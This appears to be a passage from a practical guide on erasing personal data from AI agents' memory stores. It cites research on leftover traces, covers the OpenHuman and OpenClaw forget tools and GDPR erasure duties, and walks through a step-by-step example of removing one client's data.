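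*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a fact could still be reconstructed in 73.5% of cases when only its exact source was deleted.

*MemLeak* (2026) tested memory that combines text and images. Following provenance to delete everything linked to a fact reduced leakage from 48.7% to 12.0%. Having a model look for traces of the fact in the remaining images reduced it further, to 2.0%. But the model flagged 21% of those images for removal, so an owner would have to review the flagged images or lose them.

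Asking an agent whether it has forgotten something is a weak test of whether the data was deleted. *MemCut* (2026) compared what memory systems found through their own search with what was still recoverable from their stores. In a system that retrieves individual messages, the search missed 5–9% of the recoverable secrets before deletion and 76–82% of those left after a thorough clean-up. The clean-up had removed the records that were easiest to find, so the system appeared to have forgotten secrets it still held.

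OpenHuman's *Memory Tools* lists a "forget" tool that removes a memory by its identifier, but doesn't mention summaries built from that memory. Summary files list their sources, so an owner can trace the affected summaries by hand, from the lowest level up.

OpenClaw's `memory forget` command lets the owner delete stored entries by session, participant or source, such as Gmail. A dry run lists what the command would remove. The real run deletes the entries traced to the selected sessions, along with their search index and embeddings, and stops later memory runs from bringing the sessions back. If an entry draws on both a selected session and another one, the command removes the whole entry, because the program doesn't separate one person's contribution from the rest of a merged sentence.

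The command does not delete the original transcripts, untracked paraphrases, outside backups or other agents' stores. Selecting a participant finds only the sessions that person took part in, so it can miss mentions of their name elsewhere. OpenClaw warns that an empty result afterwards doesn't prove that nothing remains.

### Removing one client's data

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, for example when it no longer needs the data for the original purpose. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Article 19 also requires it to tell anyone it has disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

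An owner who runs an agent purely for private life usually has no such duty, but the self-employed architect does. Suppose a former client, Anna Berg, asks the architect to erase her data. The architect may have to keep Anna's invoices for tax, and might keep some letters in case of a dispute about the building. Neither reason justifies keeping the agent's daily digests that mention Anna.

Suppose also that the architect uses the May 2026 version of OpenHuman. That version had no filter by sender, so she connected it to a second Gmail account that holds only her 600 project messages. Of these, 40 are to or from Anna, and 12 others mention or quote her. Some of the rest are from a supplier who is also called Anna Berg, and those should stay.

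At 500 tokens each, the 548 remaining messages come to 274,000 tokens. With so few messages, deleting the whole store and rebuilding it is safer than removing entries one at a time.

| Step | What the architect does | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for Anna's email address, phone number and name, and sets aside the supplier's messages | The list has 52 messages |
| 2 | Pauses the sync | An hour later, the number of chunks hasn't changed |
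| 3 | Writes down the identifiers of the chunks from those messages | Each message has at least one |
| 4 | Deletes the messages from the second account, empties its trash and changes the forwarding filter | A search that includes the trash finds none of them |
| 5 | Closes OpenHuman, deletes its database and generated files, and removes Anna from her own notes and saved chats | A text search of the whole folder finds neither Anna's address nor a few distinctive phrases from her emails |
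| 6 | Restarts the sync and lets the program rebuild its summaries | The store covers 548 messages and contains none of the old identifiers |
| 7 | Asks the agent for specific facts, such as Anna's phone number and her budget | It finds nothing, and doesn't give the supplier's details instead |
| 8 | Asks TinyHumans to delete its copies and those held by Composio and the model provider | The reply covers each company and gives a date |
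| 9 | Deletes old backups, or notes when they expire | A search of the oldest remaining backup finds nothing, or she has a date for deleting it |
| 10 | Repeats the text search a week later | It still finds nothing |

A chunk's identifier depends on its text, so the list from step 3 shows in step 6 whether any of Anna's messages have come back. The list has to exist before step 5 because the data needed to make it is gone afterwards.

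If step 6 shows that the store is almost empty, the program has probably kept its old bookmark for the account and is fetching only mail that arrived after it, so the architect needs to reset the connection.

Restoring an old backup a year later will bring back Anna's data, so the user should keep a note to repeat the deletion. For a store of 50,000 messages, rebuilding all the summaries could be too expensive. The user would then have to trace which summaries used Anna's chunks, and delete and rebuild only those.

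In step 4, Anna has to be removed from the list of forwarded senders, and the filter also has to reject messages that contain her address, because a builder's next reply may quote one of her old emails. The architect therefore has to store her address to keep the rest of her data out.
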